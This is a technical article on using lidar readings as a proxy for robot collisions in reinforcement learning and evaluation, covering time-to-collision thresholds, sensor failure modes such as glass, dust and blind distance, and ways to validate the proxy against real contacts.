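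Even with the body subtracted, the formula produces false alarms. A post at the position in the 60-degree example would pass 26 cm from the car's side if the car kept going straight. Weber AGV claims that the method prevents false braking for side walls, but this is true only of beams pointing directly sideways or backwards. Suppose the example car drives parallel to a wall at 2.4 metres per second, with 0.30 m between the wall and its side, so that it will never hit the wall. The beam over the front corner hits the wall further ahead, with a clearance of 0.36 m and a closing speed of 1.33 metres per second, so the formula gives a time to collision of 0.27 seconds.

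The home robot's corridor solves most of this. The developer keeps only the points that the car's width, plus a small margin, will sweep over, and divides each point's forward distance from the bumper by the car's speed. *Time Distance* (2019) instead calculates the time to collision for points on the vehicle's edge, such as the four corners of a rectangular robot. It uses the obstacles' velocities relative to the vehicle, so it can handle moving obstacles if another source supplies those velocities. A developer would probably want extra points along the bumper, since a calculation using only the corners could miss a thin post between them.

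Successive scans can provide a rough closing speed for moving obstacles. AIRacer UCF's *AEB Systems*, another lab guide, describes dividing the change in a beam's range by the time between scans. The guide uses the cosine formula for its exercise, and noise is a good reason to prefer that formula. With a 1 cm error in each reading, the speed calculated from the change in range has a typical error of 0.14 metres per second at 10 scans a second, rising to 0.57 at 40. The beam may also hit a different object in the second scan, which can look like a sudden high-speed approach.

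### The F1TENTH simulator's own collision test

F1TENTH Gym, the racing simulator from which Clement and colleagues transferred a policy to a real car, uses this calculation to label collisions with walls. Its function takes the scan, the car's speed, the beam angles, a threshold and a table of s(θ), the distances from the laser to the sides of the car. It returns whether the car has collided and at what angle.

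F1TENTH's *Base Classes* shows that this test detects only collisions with the surroundings. The simulator detects contact between two cars by checking whether their outlines overlap. The physics step is 0.01 seconds by default, so a car at 2.4 metres per second moves only 2.4 cm per step.

The wall label is thus a range-based proxy calculated under very good conditions, with the same blind spots as a real scan. The simulated lidar covers about 269 degrees. If the example car reversed straight into a wall, the rearmost beams would still show about 35 cm of clearance at the moment of contact. F1TENTH's *Collision Models* describes a different method for a newer version of the simulator, written for the numerical library JAX. This method checks the car's outline against both the map and other cars. The same driving could produce different collision rates in the two versions.

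This also limits what a developer can learn by testing a proxy in the older version. If a time-to-collision proxy agrees with the simulator's wall label, this mainly shows that the developer implemented the same formula correctly.

### Setting the threshold from delay and braking distance

A threshold for recording contact only has to allow for measurement error. With noise of 1 cm, a clearance below about 3 cm is a reasonable starting point. A threshold for preventing contact has to leave room to stop, and the formula behind Srouji and colleagues' emergency brake can supply it as a time to collision:

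T = d + v / 2a

Here a is the car's deceleration, and the delay d should include everything that happens before the brakes take effect. With 10 scans a second, an obstacle can cross the threshold just after one scan and remain undetected for 0.1 seconds, during which the example car travels 0.24 m. If the rule requires a second scan to confirm the first, the delay grows by another 0.1 seconds.

If computation and brake actuation together take 0.05 seconds and the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared, then at 10 scans a second the delay is 0.25 seconds and the braking term is 0.30 seconds. The threshold is therefore 0.55 seconds, or 1.32 m of clearance straight ahead. At the RoboRacer's 40 scans a second, it falls to 0.40 seconds, or 0.96 m. The original fixed threshold gave 0.05 m of warning at the bumper, which is useless at either rate. At 10 scans a second, the car would usually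 hit the wall before any scan fell within that margin.

The deceleration should come from a braking test on the floor where the car will drive. *f110_gym.envs package*, the documentation for a modified copy of the simulator, lists a maximum acceleration of 9.51 metres per second squared, which assumes excellent grip. Even braking that hard may not prevent a collision if the threshold is a fixed time. Weber AGV suggests 0.5 seconds and expects a car travelling at 10 metres per second to stop before it hits an object 5 metres away. Braking at 9.51 metres per second squared with no delay, the car would need 5.3 metres to stop and would hit the object at about 2 metres per second.

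A time-to-collision threshold needs a small distance threshold alongside it, because a car stopped against a wall has no closing speed and its time to collision is therefore infinite.

### Requiring more than one scan

*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* points out that most training systems for robot navigation treat every collision as a complete failure and restart the episode, so a false alarm can end an episode unnecessarily. If one scan in a thousand gives a false alarm and the errors are independent, about 39% of 500-scan episodes will contain at least one. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces that to about 0.05%. But many errors aren't independent. A dirty lidar cover can produce the same false reading in every scan, and requiring consecutive alarms won't filter that out.

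The home robot provides some measured evidence for waiting, although from a different signal. Its software recognised the user's gestures from muscle activity and required at least 6 of 11 consecutive predictions to agree. This majority vote alone cut false positives for the left hand from 4.2% to 0.3%. The full filter, which also used smoothing and a confidence limit, took 0.24 to 0.44 seconds to respond. That delay is acceptable for a gesture, but the example car would travel at least 0.58 m in that time.

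A reading that hovers around the threshold can also turn one close approach into a dozen separate alarms. Weber AGV's guide suggests braking when time to collision falls below 0.5 seconds and allowing normal driving again only when it exceeds 1.5 seconds. *Trajectory Generation with Fast Lidar-based 3D Collision Avoidance for Agile MAVs* (2020) similarly uses two distances for a drone, one for a warning and a shorter one for a collision, so that its decision doesn't switch back and forth at the edge of an obstacle. With two thresholds, a developer can count everything from the first alarm until the reading rises above the higher value as a single event.

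Waiting for a second scan can also miss real contacts. If the example car scrapes past a post at 2.4 metres per second, the post touches the lidar-covered part of the car's side for only about a tenth of a second. At 10 scans a second, the lidar usually captures the contact in just one scan, so a rule requiring two in a row would record nothing. One solution is to require two scans before ending an episode, but save every single-scan alarm for a person to check later.

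## How range sensors mislead the proxy

Even with a correct formula, a reading that is too long or missing can hide a contact, and one that is too short can produce a false alarm. One falsely short reading is enough to trigger a minimum-range alarm, but a contact is missed only if every beam that should have hit the object fails. Rain and dust therefore cause mostly false alarms, while missed contacts come from objects that every beam fails to measure correctly or that no beam reaches.

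### Glass, mirrors and dark surfaces

A lidar measures distance from returning light. A rough wall scatters light in all directions, so some of it returns whatever the angle. Clean glass lets most of the light through and reflects the rest in one direction. According to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026), a lidar detects glass reliably only from close up and nearly head-on. Otherwise, its beams pass through and measure the distance to the room behind, so a glass wall looks like an opening, perhaps with a few short readings in it.

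Those few readings are useful because the shortest line from the lidar to a flat pane meets it at a right angle, so the beam most likely to detect the glass also gives the minimum. The minimum could catch a pane that an average of the lowest 11 readings would miss. It will still fail if the beam perpendicular to the pane's surface passes beside the pane, as it can with a half-open door.

A developer can check for this by parking the car at several angles to each glass surface and looking at the raw scan. In a laboratory, a strip of tape on the glass at lidar height is often enough to fix the problem. For whole buildings, *GlassGuard* (2026) combines camera images with lidar readings to add missing panes to a robot's map. Its panoramic version recovered 85% of the glass in nine building-scale scenes, with 2.1 km of driving. A proxy could use such a map to shorten any reading that passes through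 a pane, but a misplaced pane would create false alarms in free space.

A mirror reflects the lidar's beam onto another object, and the lidar measures the whole path as if it were straight. If a mirror is 1 metre away and the reflected chair is 2 metres from the mirror, the reading is 3 metres. *MirrorGuard* (2026) detects such readings because they place a point behind an opaque mirror, where no direct beam can reach. If the mirror's position is known, the developer can replace the reading with the distance to the mirror. The test is less certain near the mirror's edges, where a beam may only partly hit it. Reflected beams caused crashes in experiments with a real F1/10 car.

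A matt black surface absorbs most of a lidar's light, so the echo may be too weak to register. The scan then usually contains an infinite or maximum-range entry. Echoes get stronger as the car approaches, so an early warning is more likely than a contact test to miss a dark bin. To find where detection becomes reliable, the developer can move the darkest object on the route towards the lidar and note where its readings become steady. Shape also affects the readings, so a flat test board isn't enough. Yokai- (2021), a user of a robotics forum, reported "not a number" readings from objects only 1 metre away, especially cylindrical ones.

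### Objects that no beam reaches

A flat lidar measures one horizontal slice of its surroundings. Han, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robot Collision Avoidance With Self-State-Attention and Sensor Fusion*, note that this limits such lidars to low robots, such as floor moppers. On a taller robot, the lidar detects a table as four legs with open space between them and misses a low kerb entirely. The scan doesn't reveal what it missed because every reading is correct for its slice, so the developer has to walk the route and look for anything the vehicle could hit above or below the scan height.

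A 3D sensor can help even if the policy needs a 2D scan. Bae and Han flatten the points from a simulated 3D lidar into a 2D scan and divide it into sectors before giving it to their policy. If the flattening keeps the nearest point across all the heights the vehicle occupies, a tabletop will produce a short reading.

Thin objects can disappear from a scan when the developer discards beams. In *Accelerated Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2021) trained a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, using the LDS-01 lidar. This sensor gives a reading for every degree, but the researchers used only 24 readings from the front 180 degrees. A chair leg could fit in the gaps between them, as it could with Tai and colleagues' ten beams. In the full scan, the gaps are less than 1 cm wide at half a metre. Dividing the scan into 24 sectors and keeping the shortest reading in each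 would give the network the same number of inputs without losing the chair leg.

Niu and colleagues left out the rear half of the scan because they assumed the robot would only move forward. But a rectangular robot can still swing a rear corner into something as it turns. The LDS-01 covers all 360 degrees, so a proxy can use the rear readings even if the policy doesn't.

### Contact inside the blind distance

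ROBOTIS's specification for the LDS-01 sensor gives a measuring range of 0.12 to 3.5 metres. If a developer counts any reading below 0.10 metres as a collision, the label depends on what the sensor's software outputs when an object is too close to measure.

For ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements* specifies minus infinity for an object that is too close, plus infinity when nothing is in range, and "not a number" for an invalid reading. Not all sensors follow this convention. The table shows how three pieces of code would treat each value if an obstacle were touching the robot. The last column applies the obstacle penalty from ROBOTIS's *Machine Learning*, a TurtleBot3 tutorial, to the raw values.

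| Value in the scan | Any reading below 0.10 m? | Same test after discarding readings outside 0.12–3.5 m | ROBOTIS's obstacle penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | Collision | No collision | Largest |
| Zero | Collision | No collision | Largest |
| "Not a number" | No collision | No collision | None |
| Plus infinity | No collision | No collision | None |

With this threshold, the usual step of discarding readings outside the sensor's limits makes a collision impossible to record. Every remaining reading is at least 0.12 m, so the robot could hit a wall in every episode and finish training with a recorded collision rate of zero.

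The ROBOTIS penalty uses only readings of 0.5 m or less. It reaches about 4.9 when all of those readings are very short, and is zero when there are none. If the readings change to plus infinity as the robot touches a wall, the penalty drops to zero when it should be largest. The tutorial also sets the reward to −50 when a separate failure flag is on, but a flag based on the same readings would miss the contact too.

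Even code that nominally follows the convention can discard the warning that an obstacle is too close. A "virtual bumper" in teaching code from Fordham University checks for obstacles within half a metre but skips every infinite reading. Python's test for infinity is true for both signs, so the code also skips minus infinity, which means "too close".

A conversion program in the ROS documentation replaces any reading below the sensor's stated minimum with minus infinity. This works only if the stated minimum is right. Harry Zhu shows in *laserscan-definition-modify.md* that one TurtleBot lidar driver sets this minimum to 0.0. A reading of zero isn't below that limit, so the program would leave it as an ordinary distance.

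Treating every zero as contact isn't safe either. In *Lidar Lite v3HP no return/ invalid measurement indication*, drbrodie describes a Garmin laser rangefinder that gave zero when nothing was in range or when it faced a reflective surface. With that sensor, this rule would record collisions in open space.

The developer can settle the question by moving a board slowly towards the lidar until it touches the sensor, and saving the raw readings. If the readings vanish inside the blind distance, the software should store the last valid one and keep the alarm on until the vehicle has backed away. An ordinary obstacle map may not do this. In *navigation stack vs sensor with dead zone*, a forum user describes a simulated robot whose lidar had a blind distance of 1 metre. When the robot came close to an obstacle, the obstacle disappeared from the scan, the software cleared it from the map, and the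 robot hit it.

The threshold must also be high enough for the sensor to take a valid reading before contact. If the example car from the previous section carried an LDS-01, a wall touching its front bumper would be 0.10 m from the sensor, inside the blind distance. The sensor makes about five scans a second, so at 0.5 metres per second the car travels 0.10 m between scans. To guarantee a valid reading below the threshold, the threshold must be at least the blind distance plus the distance travelled between scans, which is 0.22 m, or about 0.25 m allowing for the sensor's stated errors.

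Newer sensors reduce the problem. ROBOTIS replaced the LDS-01 in 2022. According to ROBOTIS's *LDS-03*, the model in use since 2025 measures from 0.05 m. It can therefore measure a distance of 0.10 m, so the same code may behave differently on an old TurtleBot3 and a new one.

### Rain, fog, spray and dust

Small particles in the air can send part of a beam back before it reaches anything solid. The rain simulation in *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) models this by replacing the true distance with the distance to a drop if the drop scatters back enough light. In a scan, such drops appear as isolated short readings that change from one sweep to the next.

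Even a few false readings from drops can ruin the minimum range. If each beam has a 1 in 100,000 chance in each scan of returning a false reading below the threshold because it hit a drop, a RoboRacer lidar with 1,081 beams and 40 scans a second will give a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds. Weather studies mostly aim to improve object detection on full-size vehicles, where one stray point matters much less, so their scores are a poor guide to the false alarm rate.

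Rain can also cause missed readings. *WeatherGen* (2025) notes that wet ground may reflect light away from the sensor, so distant points disappear from the scan.

Fog is a particular problem for a collision proxy because the proxy depends on short-range readings. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes false points from fog that are noticeable at close range and can hide real objects. According to *Fog-FWL* (2026), typical lidars output only the two or three strongest echoes for each beam, and in dense fog an object's echo may be weaker than the fog's. The same beam can then give a false alarm and fail to detect a wall behind the fog. If the sensor does record the wall's echo, software can sometimes recover it by choosing among the echoes.

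A common filter for isolated points removes any that have few neighbours. This may work for scattered drops, but *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) explains that it fails in heavier rain or fog because the droplets can be so dense that every false point has plenty of neighbours. Wheel spray could defeat the filter in the same way.

Another approach uses echo strength, which many lidars report as an intensity value. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) tested this on dust, using software for self-driving vehicles. Dust echoes are typically weak, scattered and short-lived. Points with an intensity of 1 or lower closely matched the dust and the ground it obscured, while traffic cones and a mannequin behind the dust gave much stronger echoes. The software separates out the ground, then deletes the remaining weak points. Because intensity scales differ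 between lidars, the software marks the weak points for each sensor before combining their data.

Dust gives a weak echo, but so can a black bin, and a filter that deletes both will make the proxy miss a contact with the bin. The developer should measure the echo intensity of the darkest object the car has to avoid and set the filter's limit below it. If dust and the object overlap in intensity, the filter also needs to check whether the point persists over time, which adds delay.

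### The ground and the vehicle's own body

A flat lidar's beams can hit the ground when the vehicle tilts. If the sensor is 12 cm above the floor and braking tips the car forward by 5 degrees, the forward beams reach the floor about 1.4 metres away. In the scan, these points form a straight line across the car's path, like a wall. At 2.4 metres per second, this false wall is close enough to set off the example car's 0.55-second warning.

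This fault is easy to recognise because the wall appears during braking and disappears when the car levels out. The developer can compare the wall's distance with the tilt recorded by an inertial sensor. On a slope, tilt relative to gravity isn't enough to identify the fault, because the car may be parallel to the ground. A stiffer mount or a slight upward angle may solve the problem, although an upward angle also makes the beams pass over more low objects.

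A loose cable on the car can block a beam just as a fixed antenna can, but it is harder to find because it moves. *The Ultimate ROS1 Guide to Laser Filters* (2022) describes filters that remove points according to their position relative to the robot and replace them with "not a number", infinity or a value the user chooses. If the user chooses zero, the filter can cause the false alarm it was meant to prevent. If the filter uses infinity, the proxy treats the blocked beam as open space.

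### How noise shortens the minimum

Noise shortens the minimum reading more when more beams hit a wall. Suppose 1,000 beams all have the same true distance, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.01 m. Each reading has a 0.135% chance of being more than 0.03 m too short, but the chance that at least one of the thousand is off by that much is about 74%. The expected minimum is 0.032 m below the true distance.

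Larger errors also become common over many scans. At 40 scans a second, about one scan each second will contain at least one reading that is more than 4 cm too short. A contact threshold of 3 cm would therefore give regular false alarms when the true clearance was 7 cm.

This calculation exaggerates the effect for most real scans, because few beams share the shortest distance. With a flat wall 1 metre away and four beams per degree, only about 65 beams have a true range within 1 cm of the shortest. The expected error in the minimum range is then about 2 cm.

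Real errors also aren't independent or equally large on every beam. ROBOTIS lists the LDS-01's accuracy as ±15 mm and its precision as ±10 mm at distances below half a metre. Repeated readings differ because precision is limited, and an accuracy error can shift all of them the same way. If every beam shares an error, the minimum shifts too, and averaging more beams won't remove it. From half a metre upwards, accuracy is ±5% and precision is ±3.5%, so the sensor could be 5 cm out at 1 metre before random variation is added.

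Edges produce another kind of error, because one beam may partly hit a post and partly hit the wall behind it. If the reading switches between the two surfaces, it can change by metres, which a 1 cm noise model would not predict. *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (2026) looked for beams with more than one return in 30 frames from a stationary lidar. To see which errors a particular sensor has, the developer can record a stationary scene for a few minutes, with some beams passing close to an edge, and plot each beam separately.

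### When the policy and the proxy share a lidar

The most serious errors occur when the policy steers using the same lidar that determines its collision penalty. If a RoboRacer hits a glass door that the lidar doesn't detect, the crash goes unrecorded and the car keeps the reward it earned for making progress towards the door. More training can therefore make the policy more likely to drive into the door, while a collision rate calculated from the same scans will still be zero.

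Niu and colleagues gave their policy 24 laser distances and also used laser readings to calculate its reward. The reward included a penalty when the measured distance to an obstacle fell below twice a threshold, and the penalty doubled below the threshold. After training in simulation, the policy steered a real robot past four bins in a corridor. This was useful evidence that it could avoid objects the lidar detected, but a test with bins and ordinary walls couldn't reveal a blind spot shared by the policy and the penalty.

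Training and evaluation can also share false readings. If dust sets off the proxy whenever the car enters a cloud of it, the policy may learn to drive around dust. An evaluation that uses the same lidar would count this as a reduction in collisions.

A contact switch would record the crash into the glass door, and a developer needs an independent record like this to measure the proxy's error rates. But the switch wouldn't completely solve the policy's problem, because the policy can't learn to treat an open corridor and a closed glass door differently if they produce the same scan. It can only become more cautious in both. Srouji and colleagues' ultrasonic sensors were a better solution for glass because the policy also received their readings.

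*Move, Don't Think* (Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) avoided the shared-sensor problem by taking its contact signal from the simulator. The researchers trained a humanoid robot with 64 proximity sensors to dodge balls thrown at 4 to 6 metres per second. An episode ended when a ball hit the robot, so it earned no reward for the remaining time. They wanted to know how much detail the policy needed from its sensors.

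Each sensor of one type produced an 8 × 8 grid of distances, giving the policy 4,096 numbers in total. Keeping only the shortest distance from each sensor reduced this to 64. With a sensing range of 2 metres, the policy using the minimums reached a 10% success rate after 770 training rounds, compared with 2,970 for the policy using the full grids. Averaged over the whole training period, its success score was about 0.30, compared with 0.02 for the full grids. Adding predictions of future contact to the minimums increased the number of rounds needed to reach 10% from 770 to 1,738.

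Sensors that gave a single distance over a wide area scored 0.138 higher on average than the minimums from the narrower grids. The researchers attribute this to the wider coverage, which is a good reason to avoid blind sectors even if the readings are less detailed. All the policies used small networks and a fixed training budget, so the advantage of the minimums may be smaller with a larger network or longer training.

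The researchers call their sensors "lossy" because they discard detail, but the readings had no noise or delay. The experiment therefore supports using several minimums as inputs to a policy, but does not show how well they would work with faulty readings. If each reading in an 8 × 8 grid had an independent error of 1 cm, the minimum would be about 2.3 cm too short in front of a flat surface. That would hardly matter to a robot dodging a ball 30 cm across. A single false echo from dust would matter much more, because it would replace the correct distance for the whole sensor.

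## Testing the proxy against real contacts

Reference labels are the independent records of contact that a developer uses to measure a proxy's errors. Collecting them takes a lot of work, so most developers would do it only for a test period, perhaps with equipment that couldn't stay on the car permanently.

### Collecting reference labels

The developer first has to decide what counts as a contact. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) analysed a study that recorded the everyday driving of 100 instrumented cars for a year. The study defines a crash as any contact with an object, at any speed, that measurably transfers or dissipates kinetic energy. The developer's definition should also cover doubtful cases. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares automated vehicles' crashes with human baselines, excludes suspected contacts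 that turned out to be road debris or a pothole. It also accepts "unknown" for details missing from a crash report, such as injury severity.

Accidental contacts may be rare, so the developer can stage more by driving the car into soft obstacles, such as foam blocks or cardboard tubes. These tests should cover the front, corners, sides and rear at several speeds. Foam may be easier for the lidar to detect than the object it represents, so it helps to cover the foam with that object's material, such as black plastic for a bin.

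Temporary bump sensors around the vehicle's whole body can record staged and accidental contacts. Before the test, the developer should press the sensors every few centimetres to find gaps in coverage, then drive over rough ground with no obstacles to see whether vibration sets them off.

In a laboratory, fixed cameras can track markers on the car and the obstacles, and software can calculate the distance between their outlines. This measures the true clearance, and so the error in the lidar's estimate. But if the tracking error is 5 mm, the cameras can't distinguish a light touch from a pass at 3 mm, and the bump sensors are needed to tell which occurred.

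Video works over larger areas but takes a long time to watch. The 100-car study used sensor readings, such as hard braking or a short time to collision, to select 90-second clips. The researchers set the triggers loosely, accepting many false alarms so that they would miss few real events. Reviewers checked more than 110,000 triggers and confirmed 10,548 events, including 69 crashes with complete data and 761 near-crashes. They could still have missed a crash that set off no trigger. Someone testing a proxy should therefore also review randomly chosen footage from periods without a trigger, ideally without knowing what the proxy recorded.

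### Matching alarms to contacts

The car and the reference equipment need synchronised clocks. If the car is moving at 2.4 metres per second, a clock error of 0.2 seconds misplaces an event by almost half a metre. Tapping a bump sensor in view of the camera at the start and end of each session provides shared events for aligning the two recordings.

The developer then merges repeated alarms from one approach and sets a matching window, the period around a contact in which an alarm counts as correct. For a contact detector, the window might run from 0.5 seconds before the contact to 0.1 seconds after it, and the alarm must start within it. Each alarm should match at most one contact. A long window makes the proxy look better than it is. If a faulty proxy raises alarms at random, averaging 60 an hour, a one-minute window will contain at least one alarm about 63% of the time, while a 0.6-second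 window will contain one about 1% of the time.

During the test, the proxy should record alarms without making the car brake. Otherwise, an alarm that prevents a crash will count as false because no contact follows it. This is one reason Srouji and colleagues' emergency-brake activations were hard to interpret. If driving without the brake is too dangerous, the developer can test the proxy separately on soft obstacles.

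### Why 90% sensitivity can mean 3% precision

Suppose a car has 20 contacts in 200 hours of driving. The proxy catches 18 of them and also gives 600 false alarms. Two fractions describe its performance:

sensitivity = contacts caught / all contacts = 18/20 = 90%

precision = correct alarms / all alarms = 18/618 ≈ 3%

The precision is low because the car rarely touches anything, so the proxy has far more opportunities for a false alarm than for a correct one. It raises three false alarms an hour, while the car has only one contact every ten hours, which makes thirty false alarms for every contact.

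Overall accuracy hides this problem. If the developer divides the 200 hours into one-second intervals, and each alarm and contact occupies one interval, the proxy is correct in 99.92% of them. A proxy that never gave an alarm would be correct in 99.997%.

If the policy receives the same penalty for each alarm, 97% of its penalties will be for driving without contact. This is acceptable if the developer wants the car to keep a safety margin and most of the 600 alarms came from real close passes. The developer can check where the alarms came from by reviewing a random sample of 100. If 20 show nothing near the car, roughly 120 of the 600 penalties were for empty space, and those penalties may teach the policy to avoid harmless places.

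The developer can't report the 618 alarms as collisions, because the true number is 20, and can't get future collision counts by dividing alarm counts by 31. If the next 200 hours produce 309 alarms, the car may have had half as many contacts, or the same number of contacts and fewer harmless close passes. To report a collision count, someone has to check the alarms. At 10 seconds per clip, reviewing all 618 would take less than two hours, though it wouldn't find the two contacts that set off no alarm.

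Precision also depends on how the developer collected the contacts. If the car hits 100 foam blocks in an hour and the proxy detects 90, with its usual three false alarms, its precision will be 97%. Staged contacts are useful for measuring sensitivity, but the developer has to measure the false alarm rate in ordinary driving.

### Changing the threshold and separating the results

With recorded scans, the developer can recalculate the alarms for several thresholds without driving again. The 200 hours might give these results:

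| Clearance threshold | Contacts caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 11 of 20 | 40 | 55% | 22% |
| 5 cm | 15 of 20 | 150 | 75% | 9% |
| 8 cm | 18 of 20 | 600 | 90% | 3% |
| 15 cm | 19 of 20 | 2,900 | 95% | 0.7% |

Raising the threshold from 5 cm to 8 cm catches three more contacts but adds 450 false alarms. Raising it again to 15 cm catches one more contact and adds 2,300 false alarms. A developer who wants a crash count might choose 3 cm or 5 cm and use bump sensors to catch the contacts this misses, while one who wants clips for a person to review might choose 8 cm. The final figures should come from drives that weren't used to choose the threshold, because the best setting on one set of recordings usually does slightly worse on the next.

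A proxy with an overall sensitivity of 90% can still miss most contacts of one kind. If the 8 cm threshold caught all 12 frontal contacts and all 5 side contacts but only 1 of 3 at the rear, the proxy would be a poor choice for a car that often reverses. Breaking the results down by speed can show whether fast contacts happen between scans, and breaking them down by obstacle type can reveal faults such as the lidar's failure to detect glass.

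These groups are small, so the counts should appear beside the percentages. Even the overall sensitivity is uncertain, since 18 catches in 20 contacts give a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. Staging more contacts can narrow the interval, particularly for directions and obstacles that rarely appear in ordinary driving.

### Whether near misses predict crashes

The 600 false alarms might still be useful if close passes predict crashes. Road-safety researchers have studied a similar question since the 1960s. In the traffic-conflict technique, observers count events in which one road user's action forces another to brake or swerve to avoid a collision. These events are much more common than crashes, so observers can record a useful number in a few days beside a junction. But observers can disagree about how serious a conflict was, as Guo and colleagues point out in their review of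 the method.

The method assumes that conflicts and crashes have similar causes and that their numbers rise and fall together. Guo and colleagues tested this with the 100-car data. In that data, a near-crash required a rapid evasive manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits, so a slow, deliberate pass near a wall wouldn't have counted. Drivers with more near-crashes had more crashes, and in the researchers' model each additional near-crash raised a driver's expected number of crashes by 23%.

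The ratio of near-crashes to crashes varied widely between situations:

| Type of conflict | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| With the vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| Single vehicle | 24 | 48 | 2 |

If these ratios applied to a learned policy, replacing 25 near misses behind other cars with 10 at the road edge would cut near misses by 60% but raise the expected number of crashes from one to five. The ratio also varied with the road surface. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, there were about 42 near-crashes per crash on dry roads and 7 on other surfaces, perhaps because braking is less likely to succeed on a wet or icy road.

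For a learned policy, the most important difference between crashes and near-crashes is whether the driver reacted. Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, they reacted in every near-crash but in only 5 of 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues still considered near-crashes usable because they wanted to study risk factors such as drowsiness, and a driver's reaction isn't one. But failing to react may be the fault a policy's developer needs to find. For example, a car that steers around every chair and then drives into a glass door may have no near misses before the crash.

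Including near-crashes also made risk factors look less dangerous. The odds that a driver was drowsy were 7.1 times as high in crashes as in ordinary driving. Adding near-crashes reduced this ratio to 4.3, but narrowed the 95% confidence interval from 3.9–12.9 to 3.5–5.4. The estimate fell for all five factors the researchers examined. They concluded that near-crashes can help identify dangerous conditions when crashes are scarce, but tend to understate the danger. These results are useful for comparing conditions, but 69 crashes are too few to provide a reliable conversion rate from near-crashes to crashes.

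More recently, the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a larger US driving study. It found high- and moderate-severity events useful for modelling crash risk, but called for more work on how well they represent extreme crashes. Severity is difficult to rate because a near-crash has no impact to measure and people perceive it differently, as *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* notes. Measuring clearance avoids this disagreement but doesn't account for speed.

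Other researchers have tried to learn a better measure of danger from driving data. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, do this without crash labels, by learning what spacing is normal in each situation and treating unusually small spacing as risky. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, object that unusual driving can be safe and common driving can be dangerous. Their method instead learns from pairs of moments where one is probably more dangerous, such as a later and an earlier moment in the approach to a crash. It gives each moment a risk score R and calculates

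P(A is more dangerous than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

If moment A scores 2 points higher than moment B, A is the more dangerous of the two with a probability of about 88%. The method doesn't need an exact risk value for any moment. On the 100-car data and the larger US study, it gave more precise and earlier warnings than the established measures the researchers compared it with. For a lidar car, a few staged approaches to foam blocks could provide similar pairs of moments.

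All these studies used human driving. Work on automated vehicles has so far found clearer uses for near misses in training. The University of Michigan's *Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that training self-driving algorithms on near misses as well as crashes made them safer. This doesn't show that a policy with fewer near misses will crash less. A policy may brake later than a person but more reliably, which would change the ratio of near misses to crashes.

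### Estimating the chance of contact from clearances

Extreme-value methods use the size of each near miss as well as the number. The developer records the smallest clearance in each run, fits a curve to the lowest values and extends it to zero. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies the same idea to time to collision in simulated traffic, with zero representing a crash. For clearance, one standard form of the calculation is

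chance of contact per run = 1 − exp(−(1 + k × m/s)^(−1/k))

where m is roughly the typical smallest clearance in a run, s describes how much it varies, and k describes how quickly very small clearances become rare. When k is zero, the term after the minus sign becomes e^(−m/s). When k is negative, there is a smallest possible clearance, and if that is above zero, the estimated chance of contact is zero.

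Suppose m is 30 cm and s is 8 cm. With k at 0, the chance of contact is 2.3% per run. With k at −0.1 it is 0.9%, and with k at −0.3 it is zero, because the fitted curve stops at a clearance of 3.3 cm. A developer would need a great many runs to tell these values of k apart. If lidar error makes every measured clearance 3 cm too long, correcting for it raises the 0.9% estimate to 1.6%.

Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, tested an extreme-value method against real crash records. They filmed traffic at signalised intersections for eight hours each and measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another, on a crossing path, reaching it. They took the shortest times from each 15-minute period and estimated how often the gap would reach zero. The method used no crash records, so the researchers could compare its estimates with the crashes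 that had occurred over four years. Four of the 12 intersections show how much the results varied:

| Recorded crashes | Estimated crashes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.5 | 0–169 |
| 18 | 36 | 0–850 |
| 7 | 0 | 0–0 |
| 7 | 387 | 4–1,981 |

The model's confidence interval included the recorded number of crashes at nine of the 12 intersections, but most of the intervals were so wide that this is weak support. The model estimated zero crashes at six intersections, but five of them had had at least one. The estimate of 387 crashes came from an intersection where queues of slow traffic produced many short gaps. A robot moving slowly through a narrow corridor could cause the same mistake, because it would have many small clearances but be in little danger. The researchers' simulations suggested that a few weeks of observation would give confidence intervals comparable to those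 from three years of crash records.

The method also assumes that near misses and contacts follow one smooth pattern. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), which describes Songchitruksa and Tarko's 2006 article on the same approach, identifies this as the implicit assumption of extreme-value theory. The assumption is reasonable for a car that passes chairs at varying distances and occasionally clips one, but it fails for the glass door because the clearances around the chairs contain no information about an obstacle the lidar can't detect.

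Anis and Zhou (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, apply a model of this kind to near misses along a whole road corridor, and cite earlier work that used sensor data from Waymo's automated vehicles. For a small car, the estimate is most useful as a warning. If the car has never hit anything but the curve predicts a contact every 100 runs, more testing is sensible. A prediction of no contacts is much weaker evidence, as the intersection results showed.

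### What zero contacts proves

Suppose the car completes 300 runs and the bump sensors record no contact. The true chance of a contact could still be above zero. If it is p per run, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p ≈ 1%

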